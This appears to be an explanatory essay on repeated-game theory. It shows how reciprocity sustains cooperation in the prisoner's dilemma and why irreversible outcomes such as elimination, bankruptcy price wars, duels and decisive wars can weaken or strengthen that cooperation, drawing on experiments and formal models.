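# Why reciprocity breaks down when a single conflict is irreversible

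## What does reciprocity need in order to sustain cooperation?

Reciprocity is the practice of answering cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with punishment. Game theorists, biologists and students of international relations use it to explain how purely self-interested parties can work together without a court or government to enforce cooperation. The explanation depends on the parties expecting to deal with each other again, because each then has a reason not to cheat now if the other can retaliate later.

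Some conflicts leave the two sides no chance to interact again. A war can destroy a state, and a price war can bankrupt a firm. A conflict is irreversible if at least one side can never return to its earlier position or take part as before. To see why reciprocity has trouble with such conflicts, it helps to know how it works ordinarily, when everyone survives to interact again.

### The prisoner's dilemma

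The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised around 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to betray the other, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a theory of cooperation on this game. The payoffs in Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, are these, in points for the player who chooses the row:

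| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does. Since both can work this out, both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than cooperating, because it averages only 2.5 points each per round.

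Repeating the game can sustain cooperation only if the players cannot count down to the end. Suppose both know that they will play exactly 20 rounds. In round 20 there is no future left to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee that, so cooperating in round 19 earns nothing in round 20, and they defect in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Rasmusen (2005) points out in a textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, that an uncertain ending does not help if the players know some date by which the game must be over, because the time that can remain still shrinks to nothing. A constant chance of another round does help, because the players face the same prospects after a thousand rounds as they did at the start, and there is never a known last round to reason back from.

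### How much the future has to weigh

The shadow of the future is how much later rounds matter to a player's choice today. The usual measure is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A point one round from now counts as δ points today, a point two rounds from now counts as δ², and so on.

One can read δ either as patience, in the way that an interest rate measures how much less people care about money next year, or as the probability that another round follows this one. The sums are the same either way, since a payoff that arrives only if the game lasts two more rounds has probability δ² of arriving. If δ is the probability of another round, the players can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total, which is two rounds when δ is 1/2 and four when it is 3/4. When players are impatient and the game might also end, the two factors multiply, so anything that might end the relationship lowers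 δ, however patient the players are. For example, someone who values the next round at 90% of this one, and sees a 90% chance that it will happen, has a δ of 0.81.

How large must δ be? The answer depends on how the players punish. The harshest rule is grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Against a player who follows it, steady cooperation earns 3 points in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A betrayal earns 5 points once and 1 point in every round after that, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

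3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The betrayer gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round, so the threat deters betrayal if the players expect at least one more round on average. In general, the threshold is the extra gain from betraying a cooperator divided by the gap between the betrayal payoff and the mutual-defection payoff, which here is 2/4.

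Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger. A player who follows it cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, so a betrayer can end the punishment by accepting one bad round. Someone who betrays once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 points, then 0 while the other side retaliates, and then 3 in each later round. Cooperating in the first two rounds instead is worth 3 + 3δ, so the betrayal brings no gain when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Deterring a betrayer who never returns to cooperation requires a δ of only 1/2, because that player faces the same losses as under grim trigger.

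Another problem with tit-for-tat, Rasmusen points out, is that the victim may not want to carry out the punishment. If both players follow the rule exactly, one betrayal leads them to take turns exploiting each other forever, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the side about to retaliate. Letting the betrayal pass restores 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − δ). With these payoffs, letting it pass is better whenever δ is above 2/3, which is also the level at which the threat starts to deter. So players patient enough to be deterred by the threat are also patient enough to prefer forgiving to carrying it out. Grim trigger avoids this problem, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect forever, but cooperation never resumes after a betrayal.

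### Tit-for-tat in the tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Axelrod organized. Entrants submitted programs, each of which played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries. The second drew 62, from six countries, after Axelrod had circulated the results of the first, and this time the players did not know how long a match would last. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat to both tournaments and won both. Axelrod's short article *The Evolution of Cooperation*, which shares its title with his book, attributes this success to four properties: a tit-for-tat player avoids unnecessary conflict, retaliates at once, forgives afterwards, and behaves clearly enough for the other side to adapt.

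In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, with extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so with different luck it could have won the original tournament. The field was also friendly, with programs cooperating 75% of the time on average, and many entrants had written theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came only 16th. Tit-for-tat also did worse when moves could go wrong by accident, a weakness that more forgiving versions address. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity does well among others who reciprocate, but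 much weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is the best way to reciprocate.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of many strategies that can support cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, which concerns equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) shows that any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if every player gets more than the worst the others could force on that player, provided that δ is close enough to 1.

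In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst that one player can force on the other is 1 point a round. So in equilibrium the players can average 3 points each by both cooperating, or 2.5 each by taking turns defecting. It can also be an equilibrium for one player to always cooperate while the other defects every fourth round, for averages of 2.25 and 3.5 respectively. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at any value of δ.

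The theorem therefore describes what patient players could sustain. It gives no reason to expect that they will arrive at cooperation, and it doesn't cover players whose future is short. Rasmusen considers it meaningless to claim that a particular behavior arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, since practically any behavior does. Fudenberg and Maskin add that players need an incentive to punish others. Where punishing hurts more than being punished, the only way to provide that incentive may be to reward the punishers afterwards, which again requires the game to continue.

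### Dal Bó's experiment

The theory allows both cooperation and defection, so experiments are needed to find out what people actually do. Early experiments gave mixed results, partly because subjects played a single long game against a preset strategy and had no chance to learn. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) reported a cleaner test with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles.

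The students played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computer terminals, for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, everyone knew that the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce. Cooperation should be similar in both halves if people simply cooperate more in longer games, but lower in the games with a known last round if they cooperate because of the shadow of the future. No two students met in more than one game, so nobody could carry a grudge or a reputation from one game to the next.

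The table shows how often the students cooperated, leaving out the first three games of each treatment, when they were still learning. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compiled the figures in this form in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* to compare them with language models' choices.

| Average number of rounds | Die decides whether play continues | Number of rounds known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
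| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% |

Cooperation rose fourfold as the chance of another round went from 0 to 3/4. In games fixed at four rounds, cooperation had fallen to 10.6% by the last round, about the level of a one-shot game. In the fourth round of games with a 3/4 chance of continuing, it was 34.6%. The students had played equally long in both, but only in the second could another round follow.

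Dal Bó also tested whether the exact threshold matters, using two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. By the formula above, grim trigger needs a δ of about 0.54 with one set and about 0.45 with the other, so a continuation probability of 1/2 falls between them. Both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds in the game where 1/2 was too low and in 18.8% where it was high enough. This difference fits the theory, even though the students had presumably never calculated the thresholds. But 18.8% is a small share, and even at 3/4, where either set of payoffs can support cooperation, most choices were defections.

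*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) confirms both points with pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 subjects. By their seventh game, 49% of subjects opened with cooperation where an equilibrium could support it, compared with 14% where none could. The effect of the continuation probability, δ, grew with experience. But a threshold that assumes the other player is willing to cooperate ignores any doubt about whether they are. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect always, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, opening with cooperation is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6, because the player must account for the payoff lost by cooperating with a defector. In the pooled data, cooperation became common only where it was worthwhile even for a player with considerable doubt about the other.

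### What the argument takes for granted

All of this rests on three assumptions. One is that another round will follow with a probability, δ, that the players' own moves do not affect. In Dal Bó's experiment, a die roll decided whether the game continued, so no student could end it by betraying the other. When a betrayal can itself end the relationship, δ depends on the players' choices instead of being fixed in advance.

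The victim must also still be able to retaliate. In the trench warfare of the First World War, by Axelrod's account, soldiers often left the enemy's ration wagons alone, although they could easily have shelled them, because the enemy could have done the same in return. This worked as long as the same small units faced each other for long periods. Axelrod makes a related point about arms control, that violations must be detected before they accumulate so far that the victim's response no longer deters. For tit-for-tat to deter a brief betrayal, the probability that the victim can retaliate, multiplied by δ, must be at least 2/3. With a δ of 0.9, the victim must be able to retaliate about three times in four.

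Finally, the victim must be able to recover from the loss caused by one betrayal. In the brief betrayal described above, the victim gets 0 points instead of 3, then 5 instead of 3 while retaliating, and ends up one point short of what mutual cooperation would have given. In the tournaments, too, a program could lose a few points in its worst round but never its place in the match. The payoff table has no outcome that eliminates a player. Game theorists would call elimination an absorbing state because play never leaves it. Dal Bó and Fréchette report one small session, with 20 subjects, in which the loss from cooperating with a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Cooperation was very low even though the chance of another round was 3/4, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 1/2. Even these subjects could lose only money, and all of them could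 keep playing.

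## How does a conflict that cannot be undone change the calculation?

The prisoner's dilemma can allow for elimination if we add a betrayal that can permanently remove the other player. *Repeated Games with Absorbing States* (Kohlberg, 1974) studies games in which some payoffs are absorbing, meaning that once the players reach one, nothing they do afterwards can change what they earn. In the definition used in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018), each pair of moves determines the payoffs for the current round, the probability of absorption, and the payoffs in every round after absorption. Unless absorption occurs, the players face the same choice again. Both works deal with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about, but the same structure also fits the prisoner's dilemma.

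### Adding elimination to the prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs remain 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who betrays a cooperator earns 5 in that round. With probability q, this surprise attack also disables the victim, who earns 0 from then on and can never retaliate. The aggressor then earns W in each later round. With probability 1 − q, the victim survives and follows grim trigger, so both earn 1 per round forever. Neither player can be disabled in a round where both cooperate or both defect.

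Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), as before. An attack is worth 5 points now, and then an average of qW + (1 − q) points per round, which is the same as 1 + q(W − 1). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[1 + q(W − 1)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1 − q(W − 1)).

If q is 0, this is the ordinary grim-trigger threshold of 2/4. Otherwise the aggressor's expected payoff after an attack, 1 + q(W − 1), replaces the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Once q(W − 1) reaches 2, the aggressor can expect at least 3 points a round after attacking, as much as from cooperation, so no δ below 1 is large enough to deter an attack.

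The condition can also be written in a way that separates the two things that might hold an aggressor back:

2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [2(1 − q) + q(3 − W)].

The left side is the immediate gain from betrayal, 5 points instead of 3. On the right, δ/(1 − δ) is the combined weight of all later rounds, and the bracket is what the aggressor loses in each of them by attacking. Retaliation accounts for 2(1 − q) of that loss, because it takes away 2 points a round but only happens if the victim survives. The rest, q(3 − W), is what the aggressor loses by no longer having a partner. This term is negative if the aggressor does better alone.

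The probability 1 − q thus measures second-strike capability, the ability to punish an attacker even after being hit first. As that ability disappears, so does the threat of retaliation, and only the partner's value is left to restrain an aggressor.

Elimination also rules out some looser forms of cooperation. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, worked out how low δ must be before permanent mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome of the ordinary game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it must be below 1/4. When δ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the players cannot sustain steady cooperation, but they can take turns exploiting each other. This arrangement does not last if every one-sided defection may eliminate the exploited player. Even if q is only 1/10, the chance that both players remain after 20 such rounds is about 12%.

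### Three constructed cases

How much elimination matters depends on W, the aggressor's payoff afterwards. The three cases below are illustrations, with numbers chosen to make the differences clear rather than to estimate any real conflict.

- **The victor gains (W = 4).** The aggressor takes over what the loser had and earns more alone than the 3 points a round that cooperation paid.
- **The victor misses the partner (W = 2).** The aggressor is better off than in permanent hostility, but worse off than under cooperation.
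- **Both are ruined (W = 0).** The attack destroys the aggressor's future along with the victim's.

The table shows the smallest δ that sustains cooperation in each case.

| Chance that an attack disables the victim (q) | W = 4 | W = 2 | W = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | none | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | none | 0.67 | 0.40 |

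If the victor is better off without the partner, even a moderate chance of success, q, makes cooperation much harder to sustain. At q = 1/2, the players must expect five rounds on average instead of the usual two, and at q = 2/3 or higher, no expected number of rounds is enough. If the victor is worse off without the partner, three expected rounds are enough even if every attack succeeds. If an attack ruins both players, the threshold is lower than in the ordinary game. The aggressor gets 5 points once but gives up 3 points in every later round, so even without retaliation, attacking is a net loss for anyone with a δ above 0.4.

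Irreversibility can therefore undermine cooperation or support it, depending on who survives and how well they do. The threshold is a W of 1, the payoff from permanent hostility. When W is below 1, a higher q makes attacking less tempting. When W is between 1 and 3, a higher q makes cooperation harder, but sufficiently patient players can still manage it. When W is 3 or more, cooperation fails once q reaches 2/(W − 1), however patient the players are. If the victor gets 6 points a round, as much as the two cooperators earned together, a 40% chance of success is enough to make cooperation fail. If the victor gets 11 points, a 20% chance is enough.

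The same formula covers a permanent break that both sides survive, such as when two firms end a joint venture and never deal with each other again. W is then what the side that broke the agreement can earn without the other. Setting the value of mutual ruin at 0 is a modelling choice, and perhaps a mild one, since it treats ruin as no worse than being exploited in every round. If ruin counted as a loss of 15 points a round, the threshold would be 0.1 when q is 1.

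An aggressor decides whether to attack based on its own estimates of W and q, which may be wrong. A government that overrates its chance of a quick victory will attack in situations where the correct numbers would have deterred it. The victim's loss does not appear in the condition, so it does not change how profitable an attack is. But a larger loss gives a player who doubts the other's intentions more reason to fear being struck first.

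### In what sense the game is "effectively one-shot"

People sometimes describe a conflict that one blow can settle as effectively a one-shot game, and this can be exactly true. A stochastic game is a repeated game with a state, such as the number of surviving players, that affects the payoffs and that the players' moves can change. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that a one-shot game is equivalent to the opening round of a stochastic game with one ordinary state and one absorbing state, which the game can never leave. If every move leads to the absorbing state, the players choose once and cannot change the result.

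In the constructed game, only a successful betrayal leads there, while mutual cooperation leads to another round. To see what difference this makes, suppose that every surprise attack succeeds (q = 1) and that δ is 0.9. Each player chooses between cooperating for as long as the other does and defecting from the start. The total payoffs to the player who chooses the row are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
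|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect | 41 if W = 4; 23 if W = 2; 5 if W = 0 | 10 |

With a W of 4, the game is another prisoner's dilemma with larger numbers, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does. With a W of 2 or 0, each player's best reply is to match the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there, even though a victim could never punish a betrayal.

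"Effectively one-shot" is therefore accurate about enforcement, because after a successful attack nobody is left who can respond to it. But later rounds still count in the decision to attack. The 23 points in the table consist of 5 from the attack and 18 from the rounds that follow, while a cooperator gets 30. In a true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the comparison would be 5 against 3, and defecting would always score higher.

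When the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation, players can strengthen it by meeting more often or detecting betrayals sooner. Neither helps against an attack that is certain to disable the victim at once. A potential aggressor has less reason to launch such an attack when it would earn much more with its partner than without.

### Why the folk theorem needs a way back

Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) extended the folk theorem from ordinary repeated games to many games in which a state changes over time, but the extension depends on a condition that elimination violates.

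Fudenberg and Yamamoto set out a version of this condition, called irreducibility. It holds if, for any two states and any one player, the other players can act so that the game has some chance of eventually moving from the first state to the second, whatever that one player does. No single player can then permanently close off part of the game. Their example is an industry in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting. A firm can fall behind for a long time, but the industry can always return to an earlier position.

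For very patient players, almost all of the payoff lies in the distant future. In an irreducible game, today's state has little influence on that future, so players can reach nearly the same payoffs and impose nearly the same punishments from any starting state. A betrayal brings a temporary gain that becomes negligible as δ approaches 1, while the punishment can last long enough to outweigh it.

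This argument fails at its first step when the game has an absorbing state, one that the players can't leave. In the constructed game with a W of 4, very patient players can average 3 points each as long as both remain. Once one disables the other, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0, however patient they are. The gain from a successful betrayal is permanent, so it does not shrink relative to the rest of the future.

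This removes the theorem's guarantee but doesn't prove that cooperation must fail. The cases where W is 2 and 0 also have an absorbing state, and patient players can cooperate in both. But Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that absorbing states can support kinds of backward reasoning that have no real counterpart in infinitely repeated games. Each game with elimination therefore needs its own analysis.

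### Games with ruin

Mathematicians began to study games that can end in ruin in the 1950s. In *On Games of Survival*, Milnor and Shapley (1956) analyzed two players with limited resources who repeat a zero-sum game until one of them is ruined. They proved that optimal strategies exist and showed how to value resources by the chance of survival they provide. *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) belongs to the same line of work. In games of survival, each player starts with a stock of capital, adds the gain or loss from every round, and leaves the game when the total becomes negative. A single bad round may not ruin a player, but it brings the player closer to permanent elimination.

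The players in those games aim to ruin each other, so the games show how much a player gains by ruining an enemy. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) examines whether the possibility of ruin also destroys cooperation between parties that could prosper together. In its model, several firms can share a market at high prices, or one of them can start a price war that lasts until it or its rivals go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is permanent. Each firm's financial strength rises and falls by chance, and a stronger firm is more likely to win a price war.

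Wiseman proves the opposite of a folk theorem. Under certain conditions, including that no new firms enter, very patient firms start a price war almost at once in every equilibrium, and it lasts until at most one of them remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms can earn a total of 100 a year by colluding, that a monopolist would also earn 100, and that a firm at its strongest has a 70% chance of winning a price war. A very patient firm loses little by waiting until it is at its strongest and then attacking, so it can secure about 70 a year on average. Its rival can do the same, but they have only 100 to share, so no division of the market can give both firms 70. Collusion must therefore end before each has had a turn at being stronger.

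The weaker firm would promise the stronger one a larger share of future profits to avoid a conflict, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it became the stronger of the two. The stronger firm foresees this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

This result holds in general when a firm's best chance of winning, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of the profit from colluding. The same logic applies in the constructed game, where cooperation fails if the aggressor's expected payoff after an attack is at least the payoff from cooperating. Wiseman gives an example where the condition cannot hold. Two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, and each sells mainly to nearby customers. Together they can make a profit of 1/2, but one alone could make only 1/4, the same as its share when they collude. Bankrupting the other shop would bring no lasting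 gain even if victory were certain, so the shops can keep prices high indefinitely.

Some historical price wars fit the theory. From 1824 to 1826, Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line fought the Exchange Line for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan, at one point charging nothing and adding a free dinner. The Exchange Line, which had far less money, collapsed. In 1903 Southern Bell Telephone bought a competitor in Richmond, Virginia, for a third of the original asking price, after five years of heavy losses. Wiseman chose these cases as illustrations, so they show that firms do fight to the finish but not how often. He acknowledges that in many more industries, several firms coexist stably.

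One reason may be that new rivals can appear. In Wiseman's model, the possibility of entry can help firms collude, because a newcomer might risk a price war against a lone survivor but not against several established firms together. Rosenthal and Spady's earlier *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (1989) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a new firm immediately replaces any that is ruined. Replacement lowers W, and the game against the new firm may be less favorable, so trying to ruin a rival is not necessarily attractive.

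Rosenthal and Spady also found a danger that the constructed cases leave out. Firms close to ruin have little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes them attractive targets for aggression. The prospect of elimination can therefore upset cooperation as soon as one side becomes weak enough, well before anyone is eliminated.

The constructed cases are also optimistic in assuming that after a failed attack the two sides settle into a hostility that is unpleasant but safe. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) examine two firms that disappear if they cannot meet their financial obligations. Collusion is usually enforced by the threat of a permanent return to ordinary competition. In some cases that threat is unavailable because a firm would use the period of competition to ruin its rival, which leaves no stable state of hostility to serve as punishment.

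A modified folk theorem still holds for outcomes in which no firm can bankrupt another without going bankrupt itself. As in the constructed case of mutual ruin, a firm can still eliminate a rival but gains nothing by doing so.

### A duel in which peace and shooting are both equilibria

A model with no temptation to attack isolates the effect of the danger of elimination. *On the Nash equilibria of a simple discounted duel* (Kehagias, 2024) analyzes a game in which two players decide each turn whether to shoot at each other. A shot kills with a fixed probability and otherwise has no effect. Each player earns 1 point for every turn spent alive and nothing for killing the other. The game ends when one or both players die, and otherwise goes on forever.

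A survivor earns no more alone than with the opponent alive, which gives the players a reason not to shoot. Kehagias proves that never shooting is an equilibrium at every discount factor, but that always shooting is one as well. A player whose opponent always shoots has good reason to shoot back, because killing the opponent is the only way to end the danger. With a δ of 0.9 and shots that kill half the time, the formulas give each player 10 points in total if nobody shoots, but only about 4.2 if both always do.

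The peaceful equilibrium is also fragile because, with no threat to support it, it depends on each side being certain that the other will never shoot. Against an opponent who will never shoot, a player does equally well by shooting or not shooting. But if the opponent shoots with any fixed probability above zero, always shooting becomes the best reply.

The players can strengthen the peace with a form of grim trigger, in which neither shoots until someone does and both then shoot in every turn. Breaking the truce now carries a penalty, but only if the first shot misses, because a dead opponent cannot shoot back. As in the constructed game, the strength of reciprocal enforcement depends on the victim's chance of surviving. With a δ of 0.9, raising both players' accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts the expected penalty for breaking the truce by about 72%, and the penalty approaches zero as accuracy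 approaches certainty.

The duelists also cannot agree to keep the peace until a set turn and shoot from then on, because each would do better by starting one turn earlier. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who know which round is last similarly defect before it arrives.

Kehagias compares the duel with the repeated prisoner's dilemma because in both games players do better by cooperating and can sustain cooperation with grim strategies. Unlike killing in the duel, betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma brings an immediate gain. He notes that even if killing earned a reward, sufficiently patient players could still be better off when neither shoots than when both do. But a player whose opponent promised unconditionally not to shoot would then have a reason to shoot, so peace would have to depend on some threat or on the players having more to lose. He also suggests that a folk theorem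 may hold for the duel. Dutta's folk theorem does not apply, because death is an absorbing state.

### Trade, security and the decisive defection

Students of international relations met the same problem when they applied Axelrod's theory of cooperation to states. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, argued that states cooperate much more over trade than over security because a single defection can be decisive in security affairs. A country that loses some exports to a partner's tariff can raise its own tariff in reply, but a country hit by a rival's successful surprise attack may have no chance to reply. The lack of a world government cannot fully explain the difference, because states trade under extensive rules without one.

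When a conflict cannot be undone, a state can accept less risk while it waits to see whether others will cooperate. Lipson, following Jervis (1978) in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argues that conditions are best for cooperation when being cheated does little harm but a general breakdown would do great harm in the long run. Lipson thinks such conditions are more common in economic affairs, where a state can cooperate first and see whether others do the same. In security affairs it must watch the other side closely, and opponents of the SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union stressed how hard it was to monitor compliance. Lipson adds that fear of a preemptive strike makes cooperation harder just when states need it most.

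The argument explains well why reciprocity is a weaker safeguard in security affairs, but it does not show that attacking is more attractive there. Jervis treats the losses from being exploited and the gains from exploiting others as separate influences on cooperation, and one can be large while the other is small. An attack can destroy the victim and still leave the aggressor worse off, as in the constructed case where W is 2, or destroy both, as in the case where W is 0. A patient aggressor who foresaw either outcome would hold back. Lipson's contrast applies fully where the loser cannot recover and the winner gains, or where each side fears that the other expects to gain by attacking.

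The line between the two fields is not sharp either. Lipson allows for exceptions on the economic side, mainly in monetary affairs, such as the US suspension of the dollar's convertibility into gold on August 15, 1971. Vanderbilt's steamboat war was purely commercial, but the Exchange Line did not survive it. Laws and institutions can also determine whether an economic defeat is final. In the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, as Wiseman notes, courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. A railroad that bankrupted a competitor in a price war could therefore still face that competitor, now operating at lower cost.

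## Can a longer future make conflict more likely?

A longer future gives players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma more reason to cooperate, but it gave Wiseman's firms more reason to fight. It can also give armed rivals more reason to fight, because a decisive fight harms both sides now but benefits the winner for as long as the prize lasts. The more the rivals value later rounds, the more attractive such a fight becomes.

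Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) made this argument in *Conflict without Misperception or Incomplete Information*, using a model with a known last round. The rivals in the model fight even though each knows how strong the other is. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) modeled the case where another round is always possible and then tested it on people.

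### Armed peace or one decisive fight

In the model, two rivals compete for a prize worth Y in every round. They have no way to enforce an agreement to disarm, so each buys arms in every round, at costs e₁ and e₂. They then either fight or settle by dividing the prize. A settlement is an armed peace, like the Cold War. It lasts one round, and then the rivals arm and choose again.

A fight destroys a share d of that round's prize, and the winner takes the rest. With no rival left, the winner then receives the whole prize in every later round without buying arms. The loser receives nothing in that round or any later one.

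To see when fighting pays, compare what the two rivals receive together. Under a settlement they share Y in every round and spend e₁ + e₂ on arms. If they fight, they lose dY once but save e₁ + e₂ in every later round. When the probability of another round is δ, they can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. Fighting therefore leaves them with more in total when

(e₁ + e₂) × δ/(1 − δ) > dY,

which is the same as

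δ > dY/(dY + e₁ + e₂).

Below this critical value, peace produces more in total than fighting, so one rival can offer the other a share that leaves both better off. Above it, no division of the prize can give both rivals as much as they expect from a fight, so at least one of them attacks, which is enough to start the conflict. McBride and Skaperdas reach the same condition by letting one rival make an offer. The smallest share that the other will accept grows with δ, until the rival making the offer does better by fighting than by giving up that share.

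In the experiment, the prize is 100 points, each side spends 30 points a round on arms, and a fight destroys 30 points. Fighting is worthwhile when the chance of another round exceeds a critical value of 30/(30 + 60), or 1/3. At that value, an average of half a round follows, so fighting now saves the rivals a combined 30 points in arms, exactly what the fight destroys. If each side spent only 10 points a round on arms, the critical value would be 0.6. If peace needed no arms, fighting would never be worthwhile, however long the future.

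These figures hold spending on arms constant. When the rivals can choose how much to arm, a longer future also makes victory more valuable, so both spend more and peace becomes even more expensive. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms, and the prize and destruction stay the same, McBride and Skaperdas's formula gives spending of 30 points each when δ is 1/3, 42.5 when it is 1/2 and 92.5 when it is 3/4. In the last case the rivals would together spend 185 points a round to share a prize of 100.

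### The split-or-flip experiment

McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer paired them anonymously, and each chose either "split" or "flip", words that didn't mention war. If both split, each earned 20 points in every round of the match. If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in that round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then earned nothing. Each student made one choice per match, knowing the probability of another round.

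| Chance of another round | Expected points from a split | Expected points from a flip | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A settlement required both players to choose to split, so settlements fell even faster than individual choices to split. Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used the same three probabilities at the same university, had shown the opposite trend.

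Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero. Five never flipped and three always did. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52 students said that a higher probability had made them more likely to flip and explained why. Two-thirds of them had flipped more at both higher probabilities, compared with 4 of the other 20. Students who understood the incentives seem to have chosen more conflict, although the question may have suggested the answer.

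Conflict was much more common with some future than with none, but it didn't rise steadily as the future got longer. Flipping was about as common at 1/2 as at 3/4, even though the expected gain from it was five times as large at 3/4. It clearly increased between the two, from 51% to 73%, only in the session where the probabilities went up from match to match. Since 1/2 and 3/4 are both above the critical value of 1/3, a player who cared only about expected points would flip at either, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students split because they disliked risk. Because no match used a probability between 0 and 1/3, the experiment can't separate the effect of crossing the critical value from the effect of having any chance of later rounds.

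The design also left out much of what makes conflict strategic. Each student made only one choice per match, so peace could not break down later and neither player could respond to what the other had done. If one player flipped, the other's choice made no difference, so each student was in effect choosing between a steady income and a lottery. The students also could not bargain, because the experimenters imposed an equal split. This restriction matters less to the prediction, because above the critical value no other split would have satisfied both sides in the model.

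### Why the folk theorem still holds

The folk theorem relies on threats of later punishment, but here a rival who has lost the decisive fight cannot punish anyone. McBride and Skaperdas therefore say their result contrasts with the usual argument but does not contradict it.

A longer future strengthens the case for whichever choice brings more later. In the prisoner's dilemma, a betrayer gains now but loses later if the partner can retaliate, so a longer future favors cooperation. In the split-or-flip game, a fight between the armed rivals brings an average of 5 points instead of 20 now, but 50 instead of 20 in each later round, so a longer future favors fighting.

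Elimination alone does not produce this result, since patient players could still keep the peace in the constructed game, where the victor is worse off without the partner. In split-or-flip, by contrast, the winner is much better off alone because guarding the peace takes so many resources. If the rivals could trust each other to disarm, each would earn 50 points a round by splitting the prize, the same amount that a fight would earn them on average in each later round, so they would have no reason to destroy part of the prize by fighting. But a side that secretly rearmed could eliminate the only party with a reason to punish it.

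### Power that shifts over time

In that game the rivals can be equally strong and stay that way, but a longer future can also lead to war when one side is gaining strength on the other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. A rising state might promise a declining one a generous share for years to come, but once it is stronger it can demand more. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war while its chances are still good. The weaker firm in Wiseman's price war had the same difficulty making its promises believable.

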